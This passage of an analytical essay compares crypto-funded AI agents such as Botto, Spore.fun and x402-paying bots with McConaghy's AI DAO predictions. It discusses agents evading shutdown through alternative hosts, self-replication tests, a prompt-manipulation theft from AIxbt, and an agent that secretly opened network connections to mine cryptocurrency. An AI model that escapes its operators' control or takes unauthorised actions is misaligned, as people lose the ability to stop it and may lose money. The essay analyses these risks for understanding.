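An agent that holds its own key can still be stopped. A TEE hides the key from whoever owns the machine, but the machine still needs electricity and someone to host it. An operator who shuts the machine down may be unable to take the agent's money, but the agent can't spend it either. Spore.fun's agents therefore came much closer to owning their funds than Truth Terminal did, but they still depended on their hosts.

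### Botto, the artist with voters

Botto is the closest real counterpart to ArtDAO. The German artist Mario Klingemann and a team of developers launched it in October 2021 as an AI artist directed by a DAO. It predates the crypto agents of 2024 and has outlasted many of them.

Software generates many images, and a second program, which models the voters' taste, selects 350 a week. Holders of the BOTTO token vote on these, and the winner is auctioned as an NFT, a blockchain token that records ownership of a digital work. The votes also feed back into the taste model, so they influence later images. The DAO's treasury and the members who take part share the proceeds.

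Unlike Truth Terminal, Botto earns money by selling the art it makes. Its first work sold for the equivalent of about $325,000 in 2021. A group of its works brought in about $350,000 at Sotheby's in October 2024, and by 2025 its total sales had reached roughly $5 million. Its buyers may be paying partly for the story of an AI artist, but paying for an artist's story is common in the art market.

Botto is an AI-assisted DAO in which people do more than provide a safety check. Without voters, the software would have no way to choose the weekly work or learn what people like. ArtDAO's basic recipe gave people no such role. In its token-sale version, people bet on algorithms, whereas Botto's members vote on the pictures. Botto closely resembles McConaghy's idea, but it is unclear whether Klingemann's team took anything from him, since an artist who already worked with neural networks could have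 come up with it independently.

| | Truth Terminal | ai16z | Spore.fun | Botto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who held the keys?** | Ayrey, then several people jointly | The fund's human managers | Reportedly the agents, inside TEEs | People acting for the DAO |
| **Who chose the actions?** | The model wrote posts; Ayrey selected them | Members advised and the AI scored them; people controlled the fund | The agents, under rules that people wrote | Software made images; token holders chose |
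| **Where did the money come from?** | A grant and donated tokens | Investors and donated tokens | Buyers of the agents' memecoins | Art sales |
| **Who owned it?** | Ayrey at first; a foundation was to take over | Token holders, through the fund | No person, by design | The DAO and its members |
| **Who could stop the agent?** | Ayrey | Its developers | Whoever hosted the machine | The DAO and its developers |

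## What did the essays anticipate, and what did they get wrong?

Some of McConaghy's predictions have come true in an ordinary commercial form. Software now routinely spends money, and he was right that an AI DAO would have to rent its computing power elsewhere. No AI has become a billionaire, and the law does not treat AIs as persons. People still disagree about whether anyone can build an AI that nobody can switch off.

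Few observers have assessed these predictions as McConaghy's. DataRobot's *Blockchain and the End of Humanity*, a blog post by someone who heard him speak in 2017, does so directly. *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on digital art, discusses ArtDAO and credits him for it. Aragon mentions him when discussing voting and governance, as do Ly and Shojaei. Recent researchers studying AI agents with money discuss the general idea without naming him, so applying their findings to his essays is an inference.

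### Money to spend

McConaghy thought AI lacked resources and that a DAO would supply them. Wallets for AI agents are now ordinary products. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, gives developers a toolkit for them, and in May 2025 it launched x402, a payment system that revives the web's unused error code 402. The 1997 web standard reserved the code for "Payment Required", but at the time nobody had a cheap way to charge a few cents for a page.

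FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how an AI agent buys data from a website. The agent requests the data, and the site replies with code 402, a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the site sends the data. The agent needs no account with the site, and no person approves the purchase. Allen and colleagues think this may make tiny payments practical. Earlier attempts failed because people disliked deciding whether each article was worth a few cents. With an agent, the user can set a policy once.

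Agents had made more than 138 million such payments on Base, a blockchain linked to Coinbase, by September 2026. The count comes from a report by the analysis firm Chainalysis, which Grigera Naón (2026) covered for Fortune in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. FintecDaily puts the total across Base and other blockchains at over 165 million payments worth $50 million, or about 30 cents each. It also reports that 87% of payments are for 10 cents or less. If that share holds on every chain, those small payments add up to about $14 million at most, and the other 13% account for most of the money.

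AI and money did become linked, but this didn't require a DAO or even a blockchain. Marino and Juels list products from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that let agents pay through the ordinary financial system. The figures above also measure what agents spend, which is weak evidence of what they earn. Grigera Naón treats repeat funding as a sign that developers now use agent payments in everyday work. But an agent whose developer keeps refilling its wallet depends on that developer for money, unlike the AI with its own treasury that McConaghy had in mind.

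According to the DataRobot post, AI wealth would become a threat only if cryptocurrency rivaled ordinary money as a store of value and a critical mass of transactions moved to blockchains. Agents have done little to bring about the first condition, because they pay almost entirely in USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that USDC settles 98.8% of their payments.

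### Money to earn

ArtDAO was supposed to live off its pictures, whereas much of the money around the agents of 2024 came from gifts and token speculation. Botto, the main exception, shares its proceeds with people, and the 2018 paper had already changed ArtDAO in the same direction. Its version of the recipe ends with the artist collecting payment from ArtDAO and checking whether the income is satisfactory. McConaghy's basic recipe has no such step, because there is nobody to pay. *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* presents ArtDAO as a long-term answer to the poor pay of artists online, which makes it a tool with an owner again. (The same passage calls it a preliminary version of Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, which is an odd thing to offer struggling artists.)

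For an agent to support itself, its income has to cover its bills. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs are for running the model, for outside tools, for servers, for transaction fees, and for failed attempts that it has to repeat.

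Their own examples suggest how thin an agent's profit margin can be. One developer reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. A different system costs about $1 an hour to run under favorable settings, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. An agent with that income and that cost would make $32 a week and take about 600,000 years to accumulate $1 billion.

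That comparison is unfair in one respect, because agents are improving quickly. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, and that figure is now too old to show what agents could earn. A more lasting problem is that researchers lack good benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together, which matters because an agent can do excellent work and still lose money on it.

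Ten years after the essays, examples remain scarce. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) maps projects that combine agents and blockchains, and it places agents that support themselves with blockchain revenue in one of the emptiest parts of the map. It also calls these empty parts the richest in opportunity, which is what McConaghy thought in 2016.

### Rented computing

McConaghy expected processing on Ethereum to be too expensive for ArtDAO and proposed renting computing power from Amazon or decentralized suppliers. Renting from decentralized suppliers has since become more realistic. Allen and colleagues report that a processor on a decentralized network can cost much less to rent than a comparable one from a cloud company. But the machines communicate over the public internet, so a job that moves a lot of data between them may be slower and more expensive. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, such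 as running a finished model, to be cheaper on these networks, but are doubtful about training a large one. Nobody has yet made a systematic comparison.

In practice, agents pay model providers for much of their reasoning. Model use is the largest category of x402 purchases, and US wallets account for 88.1% of it. FintecDaily connects the US share with the strong position of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though a wallet's location doesn't show whose model the payment was for.

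When an agent runs on a rented server and uses an outside company's model, the hosting company or the model company can stop it. The program on the server collects information and sends it to the model, which returns a decision, and the program then signs a payment. If the hosting company closes the server, the program stops. If the model company closes the account, the program keeps running but receives no decisions, so in both cases the money stays in the wallet.

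Amazon itself now takes part in this market. In June 2026, Coinbase and Amazon Web Services (AWS) connected x402 to two AWS services, according to BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026). This makes it easier for agents to buy things on the web, though companies can still refuse to sell to them.

### Can anyone switch it off?

Allen and colleagues list the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among five common misconceptions. They think it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". In AI, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, which they call intelligence autonomy. In blockchain, an autonomous program resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which they call execution autonomy. A wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. The agent can pay without waiting for a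 person, but its operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

The weaker meaning is now common in research on agent payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in this area, defines an autonomous financial agent partly by its ability to transact without human approval for each payment. A company's purchasing bot could qualify even if the company could delete it at any time.

McConaghy treated an AI that used a smart contract as if it were as permanent as the contract itself. That is reasonable for his simplest voting bots, since a weighted sum of three numbers can run inside the contract. A large language model is far too big to run there, so a bot that uses one depends on a server that somebody can shut down.

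An outsider can also freeze an agent's money. Circle and Tether issue the main dollar-pegged tokens, and both freeze them when sanctions require it. Nearly all agent payments use USDC, Circle's token, so Circle could in principle freeze most of the money agents spend. An agent could avoid this by holding ether, but then its budget would rise and fall with ether's price.

The best reply to all this is that money can buy a way around a single operator. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that needs no ongoing human participation. It must have four properties:

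- It can carry out tasks without a person watching in real time.
- It can obtain and spend enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- It can continue on other infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- It can change its own behavior or tools as conditions change.

This is very close to McConaghy's "AI that owns itself, that you can't turn off", but with specific conditions. On their scale, a Level 1 agent uses tools but depends on a sponsor. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but loses everything if its host shuts it down. A Level 3 agent can survive the loss of a host, and a Level 4 agent can also adapt. They call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility", without giving a date, and accept that no complete one exists. One obstacle is that agents are unreliable over long tasks, because small early errors accumulate. Another is that an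 agent that modifies itself may get worse at things it used to do well.

Qu and colleagues' examples of partial progress are less convincing. They describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot managing a crypto wallet, but the bot could not make a payment, so by their own definitions it belongs at Level 1. Spore.fun is a better example because its agents reportedly held their own keys, but their income came from memecoins, and Qu and colleagues consider such a narrow source fragile.

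They also consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents, and answer that central control can make them rarer but can't rule them out. This seems right, and one durable agent could do a lot of damage. But this claim is weaker than McConaghy's, because with enough cooperation, people can turn off an AI that survives only by finding hosts willing to keep it.

Allen and colleagues also take the risk of "unstoppable autonomous agents" seriously. They discuss it separately and cite tests by Black and colleagues, in which models managed many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers but not the whole process. Identity checks were especially difficult for them. Models may improve at most of the steps, but the companies that run the identity checks decide how strict they are. So the two papers disagree less than their headline claims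 suggest. An agent would need a wallet to operate independently of its operator, but having a wallet doesn't make it independent.

### Bots that vote

McConaghy wanted bots to vote because token holders were too busy, and low turnout is still a problem. Allen and colleagues describe widespread apathy in DAOs, where low participation lets a minority take control. Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders often decide the outcome of votes, and that founders and investors have soured on DAOs.

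Bots could reduce a whale's influence by voting with tokens that would otherwise go unused. Suppose a whale owns 15% of the tokens in a hypothetical DAO where only 25% of all tokens are usually used to vote. The whale then casts 60% of the votes. If bots voted with all the remaining tokens, the whale's share would drop to 15%. But if those bots all used the same model, the model would replace the whale as the biggest influence on the result. Using different models may not fix that, since Allen and colleagues note that different models tend to fail in similar ways.

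Development was slow. In 2024 Ly and Shojaei concluded that none of the earlier projects they reviewed had effectively used AI to help govern a DAO. By 2026 Ballandies and colleagues could cite agents that draft proposals and submit them to the blockchain.

AI delegates vote on behalf of members. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn in *Slaying the Dragon* that members may trust these delegates too much, that a delegate may use too narrow a range of information, and that people may learn to game it. McConaghy's linear classifier is easy to game. For example, the invented formula for The DAO given earlier rejected a contractor's request for 6% of the fund but approved the same contractor's request for 2%. A contractor who knows the formula can get 6% by submitting three proposals for 2% each. A language model might detect this trick, but its weaknesses are harder to find in advance.

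Botto's members face a version of the information problem, even though people do the voting. According to *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026), their votes steer the system, but the software decides which images they see. The paper relies on Botto's own documentation, without interviews or an analysis of votes, so it shows how the design limits voters but not how much they mind. McConaghy concentrated on who casts the vote, but an AI that chooses the options may have as much influence as one that votes.

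### Property, copyright and tax

McConaghy guessed that tax might push governments into recognizing AIs as persons, but this hasn't happened. Qu and colleagues write that legal systems do not recognize AI software as an independent actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators responsible. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot over a teenager's suicide.

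*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and states that agents can't own assets, make binding agreements or receive payments directly. The claim about payments is technically wrong, since a program with a private key can receive crypto. The legal point is sound, because even if a program controls money that only it can sign for, a court will look for a person or company behind it.

McConaghy acknowledged that ArtDAO could not hold a copyright under the law at the time. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. ArtDAO could still sell its images, but it might have no exclusive rights to sell with them, which weakens the fifth step of McConaghy's recipe.

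An AI with no legal standing can't be a taxpayer, so tax authorities will look for a human taxpayer, such as Ayrey in Truth Terminal's case. McConaghy's tax puzzle arises only if no human controls the money.

Qu and colleagues think there may be a practical case for limited legal personality, similar to a company's. Their reason is compensation rather than tax, since someone harmed by an agent needs a defendant with assets. They also recognize that owners could abuse this status by letting liability fall on the agent while they keep the benefit. They would rather make the agent's funds open to seizure and keep the people who deploy it liable too. Allen and colleagues raise a harder case, in which no human directs an agent's transactions. US financial rules mostly apply to exchanges and to those who run services for others, so it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue.

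### Three routes to harm

Marino and Juels argue that crypto gives AI agents three new ways to do harm. The first is autonomy. No bank controls the agent's money, so there may be nobody who can halt a payment, reverse it or delete a harmful contract. The second is anonymity. Blockchain accounts have addresses instead of names, which makes it hard to trace a fraud to an agent, or even to notice that an AI was involved. The third is automaticity. A smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.

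In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. The scheme can keep taking people's money after someone switches the agent off.

McConaghy saw the first danger clearly. He did not present the other two as dangers, although one of them, automaticity, appears in a harmless form in his design. In the token-sale version of ArtDAO, outsiders run the image software for a guaranteed reward. He also feared that people would hand control to bots without meaning to, which none of the three routes covers. A 2018 post on the Oxford Law Blogs comes closer to this fear. It describes The DAO as having "artificial responsibility", because people had given it control that they couldn't easily take back. On this view, a program can be dangerous without being intelligent. For example, a simple bug could make a hotel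 run by a DAO lock out its guests.

The failures so far look more like bugs and thefts than a takeover. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in ether. Both agents lost money, whereas McConaghy had worried about agents amassing it. In a third case, closer to his fear, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

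Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are easier to stop in practice than in theory. Exchanges can check identities when people convert crypto into ordinary money, issuers can freeze tokens, and the Ethereum community reversed the theft from The DAO, McConaghy's own example of money that nobody could turn off. The community is unlikely to do the same for a mistaken tip.

For everyday errors, the more promising defense is to limit beforehand what the agent can do, because blockchain payments can't be reversed, as Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets that give agents only delegated authority, with spending caps, approved recipients, emergency revocation and human approval above a threshold. A $1,000 cap would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer. But a self-owning AI was supposed to be free of limits set by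 someone else, and this cap would have been one.
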